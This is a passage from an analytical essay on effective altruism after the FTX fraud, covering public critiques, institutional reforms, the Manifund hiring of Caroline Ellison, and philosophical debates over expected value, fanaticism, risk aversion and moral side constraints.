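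Three books in 2025 took the criticism to a wider public, though FTX is not the main subject of any of them. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks the futures that technology billionaires promise, including the settlement of space. If he is right that people won't spread beyond Earth, the largest estimates of the future population are far too high. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10¹⁴ would be unaffected, because it assumes that humanity stays on Earth.

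Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, compares AI companies to colonial empires. Hao reports on workers in Kenya who sorted through abusive text for OpenAI and on communities in South America that opposed data centres. Critics who accuse others of neglecting people need to identify those people, and this kind of reporting does so more persuasively than another analysis of Bostrom's work.

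In *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two kinds of hype, because both exaggerate what the systems can do. That argument gets weaker as the systems improve, but their objections to how companies treat workers and artists don't depend on it and may even get stronger.

By April 2026 Crary could tell the history of longtermism without mentioning FTX or Bankman-Fried. In the public talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) traced longtermism from a transhumanist mailing list of the 1990s to today's AI companies, and accused longtermists of giving those companies a moral excuse for the damage they do. The rich donors in this history are Musk, Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave the Future of Life Institute $650 million in 2021.

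Crary also said that people who fear extinction often try to block regulation aimed at other harms. Her evidence is a quotation that ranks racial justice and related issues below the danger of machines taking over. But someone can rank the dangers that way and still support regulating both.

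## What effective altruists disowned and what they kept, 2022–2026

On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote in a Twitter thread that he thought FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. If they had, he wrote, they had entirely abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He also admitted that FTX's good reputation came partly from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and said he was ashamed if that had helped to hide a fraud.

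MacAskill cited earlier publications by effective altruists to show that the principles were older than the scandal. The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed integrity among its guiding principles in 2017. In *The Precipice*, Ord had warned that people who believe something immensely important is at stake feel free to do whatever it takes, and that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause. Karnofsky's essay on the perils of maximisation was two months old. MacAskill also cited his own *What We Owe the Future*, which had argued that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome.

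A strict utilitarian can accept the point about naive calculations. Most people who steal for a good cause overestimate their chances of getting away with it, and when they fail they destroy trust that honest charities depend on. But someone who is honest only for this reason will steal whenever he calculates that it would do more good than harm. If Ellison's testimony is right, Bankman-Fried had already considered an argument much like MacAskill's and rejected it. Only a rule that holds whatever the outcome would have stopped him, and MacAskill had only called such a rule plausible.

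Effective altruists had written clearly against fraud before 2022, but it's hard to say how many of Bankman-Fried's admirers had read those passages. 80,000 Hours withdrew its endorsement of him and, in May 2023, announced changes to its advice. It warned readers more strongly about the harm that ambitious projects can do to others and about pursuing a single goal to extremes, but it kept expected value as its main way of comparing options.

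Zachary Robinson, who has run the Centre for Effective Altruism since 2024, attributes the collapse to fraud. He thinks effective altruists went wrong by trusting people too easily and too fast, and he doesn't blame the movement's way of reasoning about how to do good.

### What there was to disown

Someone can reject fraud and still believe nearly everything else Bankman-Fried said in public. When critics and defenders asked whether effective altruists had learned their lesson, they often had different ideas in mind and so talked past each other. In the table below, naive expected-value reasoning means acting on a direct calculation that omits indirect harms, one's own likely errors and moral rules.

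| Idea | Example | Someone who rejects it can still |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Promising to hold deposits, then passing them to Alameda | Stake their whole fortune on a favourable bet |
| Naive expected-value reasoning | Counting the lives that stolen money could save, but not the lost trust or the chance of failure | Break a promise when a fuller calculation favours it |
| Risk neutrality | Preferring a 10% chance of donating $15 billion to donating $1 billion for certain | Rank AI safety above bednets after a discount for risk |
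| Ranking causes by expected value | Comparing the lives saved per $100 by AI safety and by bednets | Look for the most effective malaria charity |

In his thread, MacAskill rejected both fraud and naive calculation. The response to risk neutrality was more mixed. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* attributes part of Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk to the movement's ideas, but calls their basic logic "fairly sound" and recommends only more nuance. Open Philanthropy continued what it calls hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail, on the reasoning that a rare success could make up for all the failures. A foundation that makes hundreds of separate grants from its own money can do this with little risk of ruin.

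Some researchers took risk aversion more seriously. In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, worked out how the ranking of causes changes for donors who dislike risk. Donors who strongly want to avoid having no effect have less reason to fund work on preventing extinction, because any given project will probably make no difference. Cage-free campaigns for hens did well under nearly all her assumptions.

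Ranking causes by expected value survived almost untouched. In 2025 MacAskill began publishing *Better Futures*, a series of essays on why people should try to make the future good as well as making sure there is one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that the future, if there is one, will be only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value, as a share of the best possible future, is:

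0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the expected value of the future from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without changing that risk would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. On these numbers, a mediocre future is a problem 36 times as large as extinction.

This is the kind of calculation Bostrom did in 2013, with a different conclusion. It involves no theft or double-or-nothing bets, so readers who think FTX discredited only those things have no reason to object, but anyone who distrusts made-up probabilities has the same reason as before.

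### Critics inside the movement

Dylan Matthews, a journalist and effective altruist, wrote in Vox in December 2022 that seeing so much of himself in Bankman-Fried kept him up at night. His section of the site had also accepted a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation that August, and he had expected Bankman-Fried to give billions to excellent causes.

Matthews blamed effective altruism's culture, which he called immature and myopic. He rejected most of the usual explanations, including earning to give, billionaires' money and longtermism. He pointed out that most longtermist money went to preventing pandemics and other threats that could kill billions of people, work that anyone can support without the moral mathematics. He wanted effective altruists to copy the practices of older philanthropic institutions and become much more risk-averse.

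Weak financial oversight and speculative grants are separate risks. A charity with audited accounts and independent trustees can still fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, and one that funds only proven malaria programmes can fail because nobody checks the books. Matthews's advice about guardrails addresses the first risk. It is easier to follow than a general instruction to avoid risk, and it would have helped more in 2022.

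A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who works in financial risk management made a similar case. Banks had spent decades developing rules for situations like romantic relationships between people who are supposed to check each other's work. Such a rule would have covered Bankman-Fried and Ellison. The commenter thought the movement's leaders should adopt the ordinary rules instead of trying to design better ones from first principles, an approach that had just failed.

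The most sweeping internal criticism came in January 2023, when about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously posted a critique of more than 20,000 words on the forum. They wrote that the movement was made up of very similar people and depended on a few closely connected funders. Its members, they said, welcomed small technical corrections but not challenges to the movement's basic assumptions or leaders. They said they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers.

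Earlier in 2022, before FTX collapsed, effective altruists had run a contest for criticism of the movement. One pseudonymous entrant warned about the conflicts of interest that came with money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, but won nothing. A commenter who gave detailed reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried eventually deleted the comment because it received so many downvotes.

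The ten also went further than Matthews in criticizing the reasoning itself. They thought that people who rely on rough personal guesses at probabilities can justify almost anything, and that these guesses look more exact than they are, though they did not object to using numbers as such. Anyone who accepts this has to doubt the ranking of causes as well as naive calculation, because the case for AI safety over bednets rests mostly on such guesses.

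The critics' proposed remedy is less convincing as a response to FTX. They argued that a more varied and less hierarchical community would have fewer blind spots, which may well be true. But professional investors with no stake in effective altruism also put hundreds of millions of dollars into FTX without noticing the fraud. The critics had also written most of their text before the crash, so they were using the crash to support conclusions they already held.

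### What the leaders had heard

In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had repeatedly warned leading effective altruists about him, starting in 2018. Several senior people at Alameda, including the co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, had tried to push him out in 2018 and then left. They accused him of dishonesty, refusing to set up basic financial controls and having inappropriate relationships with subordinates. According to Alter, MacAskill and Beckstead were among those who heard such concerns.

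None of the early employees told Alter that they had foreseen a crime on this scale. They had described a man who misled colleagues and kept poor accounts, and FTX's enormous success over the next three years must have made their complaints look like the aftermath of an ordinary quarrel between founders. Leaders who had heard both sides could reasonably have remained unsure about him.

What some of them did while unsure is harder to defend. Beckstead ran Bankman-Fried's grant programme and MacAskill advised it. The Standard notes that MacAskill reportedly also put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk. In messages later disclosed in a lawsuit, Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill said he very much did. The movement's leaders could have accepted the donations without lending him their reputations, and they could have asked for audited accounts. Either precaution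 would have been a small burden compared with the sums he was promising.

MacAskill returned to the subject in a forum post and several podcast interviews in the spring of 2024. He no longer thought that Bankman-Fried had carefully calculated that fraud would do the most good. He thought hubris and a failure to think fit the evidence better. He may be right, since nobody has found such a calculation. This explanation is also less damaging to MacAskill's ideas than the one implied by his first thread, where he supposed that Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above ordinary moral constraints.

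### Boards, lawyers and grants

The collapse changed the movement's legal structure more than its philosophy. Effective Ventures housed Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a claim against it for FTX's money endangered all three. MacAskill and Beckstead sat on its British board while also working on the Future Fund, which was funding Effective Ventures' projects.

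Effective Ventures appointed an interim chief executive for each of its two legal entities, and Robinson was one of them. Rebecca Kagan explained on the forum that these executives handled the legal response and other matters that affected the whole charity, while project heads remained responsible for their own programmes. MacAskill and Beckstead left the board. Two other British trustees, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel, had wanted to leave about a year earlier but stayed to help the charity through this difficult period, according to an announcement republished by The Nonlinear Library.

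At the end of 2023 Effective Ventures decided to break itself up and let its projects become independent charities with their own boards. This dealt with a weakness that the FTX collapse had exposed, because a lawsuit against one charity would no longer threaten the others. The movement still depended on a few donors, and with Bankman-Fried gone, Open Philanthropy provided an even larger share of its funding.

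Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. That finding did not settle what leaders had done with the earlier warnings. In 2024 Rob Bensinger, who worked at an AI safety institute, asked on the forum why nobody had carried out a proper inquiry into the movement's dealings with Bankman-Fried. A small task force led by Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism had meanwhile collected suggestions on boards, whistleblowing and conflicts of interest, but it could not require organisations to adopt them.

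Grants from FTX were a more direct test, since recipients could show what they thought of the fraud by returning the money. *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, a post on the forum, accused members of hypocrisy. It said they wouldn't call the collapse a fraud because they weren't lawyers, but argued confidently about how far back a bankruptcy court could go to recover payments. It also said they showed almost no sympathy for FTX's customers.

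Other effective altruists replied that a researcher who had already done the work had no more obligation to return the money than an electricity company that FTX had paid for power. That argument is reasonable for money spent in good faith before the collapse, but it doesn't cover money that was still in the bank. Most organisations returned some of the money and kept the rest. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund and eventually returned about $1.7 million, on top of its legal fees.

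### Careers and spending

In the week of the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments and said it would have to raise its standards for such grants. Karnofsky explained that far less money was now available for the same projects. Someone who ranks grants by expected value would do the same, since a smaller budget pays for fewer projects even if their ranking stays the same.

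Effective altruists then gave AI a higher priority. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, which it thought might arrive by 2030. It kept its existing pages on other causes online. Robinson said he wanted somebody to provide career advice for people interested in other causes, but the centre didn't have the staff. That October, MacAskill urged effective altruists to take on more of the problems connected with advanced AI, including concentration of power and the treatment of digital minds.

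These decisions followed rapid progress in AI, and nothing suggests that FTX greatly influenced them. They do show that the organisations most closely associated with Bankman-Fried still chose causes in much the same way as when they were praising him.

In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson said that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that global health has received much more money for many years. He gave no figures, but older ones support him. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly 12% of its grants up to then. GiveWell directed close to $400 million in 2024 alone, nearly all of it to health and poverty.

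So most of the money hasn't gone to the causes the strong longtermist argument favors. One reason is that health charities can spend much more on bednets and vaccines than small AI research groups can spend on their work. Another is that Open Philanthropy had deliberately divided its budget between causes since long before FTX, so that no single theory of what matters most would determine all its spending. Its giving was always more moderate than what Bankman-Fried argued for on podcasts.

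All seven founders of Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at about $38 billion, based on the company's valuation in February 2026. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given away in its history. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Not all of the money will go to effective altruist causes, and Anthropic's chief executive keeps his distance from the movement. But charities are again making plans around the shares of one fast-growing company. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised them to prepare by investing in "high-integrity conduct".

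### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

In September 2026 effective altruists argued publicly about what such conduct requires. Caroline Ellison was on the staff of Manifund, a small charity whose website lets donors find and fund projects, many of them in AI safety. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, estimates that it moved about $10 million in a year with the equivalent of two full-time staff.

Ellison began her two-year sentence in November 2024 and left prison in January 2026, according to The Block. Chen liked her old blog and wanted to meet her, so he invited her to Manifest, a festival that Manifund had started. At his booth there, she asked about joining his team. She began a work trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August, under the name Carol. On 3 September, Carol N (2026), in *Work at Manifund or Mox*, invited readers to apply for jobs at the charity.

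Eight days later Chen revealed her identity in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (2026), which he and "Carol" both signed. He apologised for what he called a minor deception, though he still thought the pseudonym was justified. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done at Alameda and FTX, and that she understood why people might not want to work with her. She had wanted to avoid a public announcement while she might still lose the job at the end of her work trial.

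Chen argued mainly for redemption. Ellison had admitted her crimes, helped return money to creditors and served her sentence, and he wanted to give her a chance to contribute again. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given early money to Manifold, the prediction market he co-founded, and had paid for the conference where he met his wife. He later said this debt had made him willing to consider her, and that he had hired her because of her interview and work trial. As evidence of her ability, he said she had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database, worth five or six figures.

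Readers quickly objected to the decision. Cate Hall called it "truly terrible judgment" and predicted that other effective altruist organisations would suffer for it. Another commenter, Electrace, thought most of Chen's reasons were personal. Electrace argued that a tool for reconciling accounts was the least anyone should expect from a person in that job, and pointed out that Chen hadn't said whether he had advertised the post or considered anyone else. Chen had admitted on X that the hire "could blow up quite badly", according to Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*.

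Robinson, responding as head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said he also believed in second chances and had once briefly managed a grant programme on criminal justice reform. But he thought a community that someone had harmed was entitled to wait until that person earned back its trust. Ellison had gone from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over charitable money within months, and he didn't think she had "done the work". He had led Effective Ventures' American charity through the crisis, and recalled that the movement's institutions had lost tens of millions of dollars and years of labour by trusting her and her colleagues.

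He said the centre would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, such as recruiting booths at its conferences, for the foreseeable future. He added that nobody runs effective altruism and that Manifund could hire whom it liked. Chen called the centre's actions "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its staff's lives harder, but did not reverse the decision.

Robinson and Chen agreed on more than the reaction suggested, since both thought that people who have done serious wrong should be able to return to useful work. They disagreed about whether that work should so soon involve other people's donations, and about who was entitled to decide. Robinson has the stronger case. Chen could have helped Ellison find a job away from charitable finance, and for two months he let her deal with donors and users who did not know who she was. The main worry about her was never competence,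 though her good work during the trial is some evidence of it.

Part of Chen's case also resembles the reasoning effective altruists said they had given up. He wrote that AI companies were warning of systems that improve themselves, that disease was unsolved and that billions of animals were suffering, so he didn't want to sideline "a pair of capable hands". In this argument, the stakes are so large that almost any useful worker seems worth hiring, while much of the damage to trust falls on organisations that had no say in the hiring. Robinson took that damage into account, but he also said that a recent fraud conviction would rule someone out of a finance job at the centre whatever the effect on its reputation, so his position is a rule and not just a more careful calculation.

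Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* reported that FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued Manifold Markets for $508,000 in 2024, then added Manifund, the charity, to the case in 2025 and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. The dispute began with a $500,000 Future Fund grant for a scheme that let successful traders on Manifold choose charities to receive money. Chen said most of the grant had gone to those charities and he had offered to return the rest. He estimated that Manifund had only about $400,000 of its own to spend, enough for three to six months.

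A forum member urged Chen to repay the full $500,000. Chen said he was considering a large personal donation to help settle the case, and would be "pretty open" to full repayment if the community would then approve of Manifund working with Ellison. The offer is generous, given that he has never drawn a salary from the charity, but whether FTX's creditors should get the money back doesn't depend on whether other effective altruists accept Ellison as his colleague.

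The collateral damage that Hall predicted soon appeared. On 23 November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which opened with a photograph of Ellison leaving court, accused the movement of giving more and more of its money to its own members.

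## Where the reasoning failed: three philosophical diagnoses

Philosophers who wrote about FTX disagreed over whether Bankman-Fried had only miscalculated or had lacked a rule that holds regardless of the calculation, such as Robinson's rule of keeping a recently convicted fraudster out of a finance job. Some blamed the figures he used, some blamed the practice of ranking gambles by expected value alone, and others thought he lacked a side constraint against taking other people's money. These diagnoses are compatible, but they have different consequences for anyone who uses expected value to argue about AI.

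The diagnoses also presuppose that reasoning had something to do with the fraud. Justin Weinberg doubted this a week after the bankruptcy, in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2022), and asked why anyone should judge a moral theory by people who fail to live up to it. Ellison's testimony a year later made the connection more plausible. Even if Bankman-Fried stole for ordinary motives, effective altruists had praised much of his reasoning before anyone knew about the fraud, so that reasoning needs examining.

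### Costs left out of the sum

Suppose an executive is thinking of using customers' deposits to cover a loss. He thinks there is a 60% chance that it will work, and he values the good he could then do at 10. If it fails, the customers lose their savings, which he counts as a loss of 8. The expected value is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = +2.8

On these figures he should take the deposits. But a failed fraud also hurts people who never had an account. Charities have to return grants, honest firms find it harder to raise money, and the public stops trusting the causes he supported. If that lost trust is worth 15, failure costs 23 instead of 8:

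0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 23 = −3.2

Now he should leave the deposits alone. He is still maximising expected value, and the answer changed only because he counted a harm he had left out earlier.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended utilitarianism along these lines in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022), published on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He compares the naive utilitarian to an archer who aims straight at the target on a windy day and misses. A better archer aims to one side in order to hit it. Chappell borrows a list of reasons for such adjustments from the philosopher J. L. Mackie: people rarely have the time or information to calculate well, their own interests distort their judgement, and others may treat what they do as a precedent. Someone who calculates that a fraud would do good should therefore conclude that he has probably made a mistake.

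The adjustment can be large. Suppose the executive feels 90% sure of success, which gives him an expected value of +6.7 even after he counts the lost trust. If only 30% of people who felt that sure had got away with it, he should use their record instead of his own feeling:

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 23 = −13.1

Bankman-Fried's confident forecasts to 80,000 Hours badly needed an adjustment of this kind.

Critics object that this makes honesty depend on the result of a calculation. Even with the lost trust counted, the executive's fraud has a positive expected value again if his true chance of success is above 70%, or if the gain is 16 instead of 10. An anonymous commenter on Chappell's post cited Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 spent on AI safety could be worth a trillion lives, and wrote that anyone who believed it would have reason to steal.

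Chappell replied that high stakes make prudence more important, and that stealing doesn't in practice increase the money available for a cause. If a theft eventually costs AI safety more in donations than it brings in, raising the value of each dollar only makes the theft worse. But his reply works only if the theft backfires. Chappell accepts that one can imagine exceptions, and he points out that many people who believe in moral rules also allow exceptions in emergencies.

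He adds that a prudent utilitarian shouldn't normally even consider violating people's rights, just as a careful driver doesn't consider swerving into oncoming traffic. That habit may be enough to restrain most people, but if Ellison's testimony is right, Bankman-Fried had reasoned his way out of it. Depositors can't tell a utilitarian who keeps the habit from one who has privately decided to make an exception for himself.

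In *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) accuses philosophers of periodically forgetting their own history. In a passage that Weinberg quotes, he complains that when something goes wrong, utilitarians blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong sort of utilitarianism, and never ask whether the theory itself is dangerous in practice. Since utilitarians judge everything by its consequences, they ought to count the consequences of spreading their own theory.

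Weinberg's reply is that most moral theories reach the public in a crude form. Nobody expects Kant's followers to abandon his theory because some people think that taxes for public schools violate their autonomy. Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, asks whether the harm that believing a theory would do counts against the theory. Such harm needn't make the theory false, but effective altruists were recruiting students and advising them on careers, so they had to care about what people would do with their ideas as well as whether the ideas were true.

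### The rule for choosing between gambles

Even if the executive gets every probability and cost right, he could still be wrong to rank his options by expected value alone. Avram Hiller, commenting on Weinberg's article, thought Bankman-Fried had treated his financial decisions like the St. Petersburg game, which made bankruptcy inevitable. Hiller suggested that utilitarians reconsider their neutrality about risk and their refusal to discount very small probabilities.

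Those small probabilities lead to fanaticism, the view that a guaranteed good, however large, is worse than any nonzero chance, however small, of a large enough finite prize. A risk-neutral person has to agree if value has no upper limit. For example, they would choose a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ lives over saving a million for certain.

Most people would like to reject fanaticism, but it is surprisingly hard to do so. Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, worked on this problem in his 2013 thesis. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) develops it further and shows why it is hard, using the example of a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers 100 years at 99.8%, then 1,000 at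 99.7%. Each swap makes the prize ten times as large and cuts its probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing such gambles has one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, means giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a vast one.
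- Timidity means sometimes refusing a tiny cut in probability however much larger the prize becomes.
- Non-transitivity means holding that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Timidity seems sensible in some cases but is harder to accept in others. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer offers to alter it so that, if it switches on, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves 999. That seems clearly better. She then offers to change those numbers to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such alterations, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginably large number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person might have to say that this machine is no better than the original, even though each alteration seemed to improve it.

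Reckless people have different problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything they had searching for it instead of building a utopia, and would continue as long as they had any doubt that it was impossible.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness as the least bad option. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the distant future. Wilkinson also feels that the donor should save the life, but he doesn't trust this feeling because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

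He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to odd commitments. One way to reject it is to put a ceiling on how good the world can be, so that extra lives count for less as the total approaches the ceiling. But then the value of helping people today depends on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt, so a donor might have to study Egyptology before choosing a charity.

These arguments don't show that Bankman-Fried was right to accept Cowen's game. Wilkinson's argument concerns prizes that can grow without limit, but a win in Cowen's game only doubles what exists, and each round cuts the chance of having anything left almost in half. Refusing it isn't timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, so someone can find the devil's offers baffling and still confidently refuse Cowen's game.

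The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule for people who want to do so. M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains it by first rewriting expected value. Start with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. In one round of Cowen's game, the worst outcome is no Earths, and there is a 51% chance of two:

0 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.02

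Buchak transforms the probability before multiplying. People who dislike risk reduce it, and how far they reduce it depends on how much they dislike risk. If someone squares it, the game is worth:

0 + 0.51² × 2 = 0.52

This person declines the game because declining keeps one Earth, which is worth 1. They would want more than a 71% chance of winning before risking the Earth on double or nothing. The table compares several gambles against a guaranteed payoff of 1.

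| Gamble | Expected value | Value with the probability squared |
|---|---|---|
| 51% chance of 2 (one round of Cowen's game) | 1.02 | 0.52 |
| 0.12% chance of 1,024 (ten rounds) | 1.22 | 0.0015 |
| 10% chance of 15 (the 80,000 Hours example, in billions of dollars) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 trillion | 10 million | 10 |

Buchak's rule gives sensible results for the gambles that Bankman-Fried discussed in public, but the last row shows that it doesn't prevent fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough prize still outweighs any reduction in probability unless value has an upper limit.

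Philosophers also dispute whether donors can be justified in avoiding risk. Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money between several charities. Snowden (2015) had argued in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason …* that risk aversion is unjustified when the aim is altruistic. Snowden's view has some merit, because if a riskier charity would save more people on average, the people it would have saved can reasonably complain that the donor chose a safer one for peace of mind. The complaint has less force in Cowen's game, where a loss leaves nobody to help.

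Disliking risk also wouldn't have made Bankman-Fried honest, only more selective about which frauds to commit. In the executive's original fraud, success gains 10, failure loses 8, and trust is unaffected. If the executive follows Buchak's rule and squares the probability of success, the fraud is worth −1.5 at a 60% chance of success, so he leaves the deposits alone. At 70%, it is worth +0.8, so he takes them.

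### Wrong whatever the odds

Now suppose the executive is certain to succeed. Nobody will find out, he will repay every customer, and the profits will go to charity. His calculation leaves out no harm and he runs no risk, so the fraud is worth +10 under either rule. Anyone who thinks he would still wrong his customers believes in a side constraint. The money is theirs, he promised not to use it, and they never agreed to let him.

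This diagnosis fits what happened at FTX most closely, since taking the deposits would have been fraud even if every bet had paid off. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* makes the related criticism that effective altruists who would never endorse stealing still argue in the same style.

It is hard to say how firm the constraint should be. Weinberg doubted that MacAskill believed, at least in so simple a form, his statement that doing harm for the best outcome is "plausibly" wrong, since any trained philosopher can think of counterexamples. Most people would break into a stranger's car to get a dying child to hospital, for instance. But if stealing is permissible once enough lives are at stake, a longtermist can claim there are always enough, because even a small theft could pay for work that saves millions of future people in expectation.

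One way to prevent this is to allow exceptions only in emergencies where the victim is identifiable, the theft would almost certainly help and there is no honest alternative. Stealing the car meets those conditions, but paying for AI research with customers' deposits doesn't, because a researcher can apply for a grant.

An absolute constraint has a different problem, because people who must never take the slightest chance of wrongly killing someone can't drive. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) notes that believers in absolute rules can give usable guidance about risk if they ignore sufficiently small chances of breaking a duty. They then have to say which chances are small enough to ignore. FTX didn't raise this difficulty, because Bankman-Fried moved the deposits on purpose, but the difficulty matters a good deal for AI.

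MacAskill and Ord offer another reason to respect moral rules, which doesn't require anyone to be sure that they are binding. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book they wrote with Krister Bykvist, they treat doubt about which moral theory is true much like doubt about facts. Suppose the executive is 80% confident in utilitarianism, under which his perfect fraud is worth +10. He gives the other 20% to a theory under which theft is a grave wrong, worth −50. Then:

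0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

He shouldn't steal, even though he thinks utilitarianism is probably true. This also explains how MacAskill could use the word "plausibly" in good faith, since he only had to take seriously the possibility that the constraint holds, not believe in it.

But the executive is again deciding by calculation, so if the fraud would do 20 units of good instead of 10, the total becomes +6 and he steals. The method can also make someone follow a theory they hardly believe. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) gives an example in which a theory held with only 1% credence determines the choice because the numbers it assigns are so large. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result, that under modest further assumptions, people who handle moral doubt by maximising expected utility must be reckless if they give any credence at all to a reckless theory.

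*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* also examines using the median judgement, weighted by how far one believes each theory, and finds that this avoids fanaticism completely. It would not protect the executive's customers, though. If he has 80% of his confidence in utilitarianism, the median judgement is that he should take their money, because the method that keeps unlikely theories from dominating the decision also keeps a constraint he finds unlikely from changing it.

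### Eight billion people

Suppose a research programme cuts the chance that AI kills everyone from 5% to 4.9%. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the programme saves, in expectation:

8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million lives

This sum leaves out future people, so the payoff can't exceed 8 billion lives. A one-in-a-thousand change in probability also isn't tiny by public safety standards. The fanaticism objection therefore doesn't apply to this argument, and someone who rejects longtermism can still accept it.

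Doubts about the probabilities do affect this argument. Under Greaves and MacAskill's main assumptions about AI, $1 billion would save 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median from the survey they cite, the cost falls to $250 a life. With the pessimistic inputs they dismissed as unreasonable, $1 billion saves less than one person. All of these figures slightly overstate the benefit, because a catastrophe late in the century would kill fewer of the people alive today.

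Advocates also have to count indirect harms, as Chappell would insist. Research meant to make AI safer might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, which is close to what Gebru said about the money that went to Anthropic. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.15. Its expected benefit is zero. The estimate of 8 million lives depends on figures like these, and hardly anyone has good evidence for them.

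Disliking risk can strengthen the case for AI safety or greatly weaken it, depending on which risk people want to avoid. If they dislike risk to the world, they give extra weight to the outcome in which everyone dies. Squaring the probability of survival makes the cut in extinction risk from 5% to 4.9% worth about 15 million lives instead of 8 million. But some donors care more about not spending their money for nothing. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* adapts Buchak's rule for them by applying it to the difference a project makes. The research programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Squaring that probability gives one in a million, which makes the programme worth only 8,000 lives.

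Critics who told effective altruists to become more risk-averse after FTX usually didn't say whether they meant the risk to the world or the risk that a donor's own efforts make no difference. The risk to the world seems more relevant for a public body deciding how to protect people, since whether a particular donor is the one who prevents a catastrophe matters much less to everybody else.

### Thorstad's corrections

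The argument from future people needs many more assumptions, and David Thorstad argues that its defenders have made some of them carelessly. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he says they confuse the total risk over humanity's future with the risk in a particular period, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations grow and shrink. Bostrom's conservative estimate, for example, counts a billion people per century for a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk of extinction has to be below about 1 in 540,000 per century.

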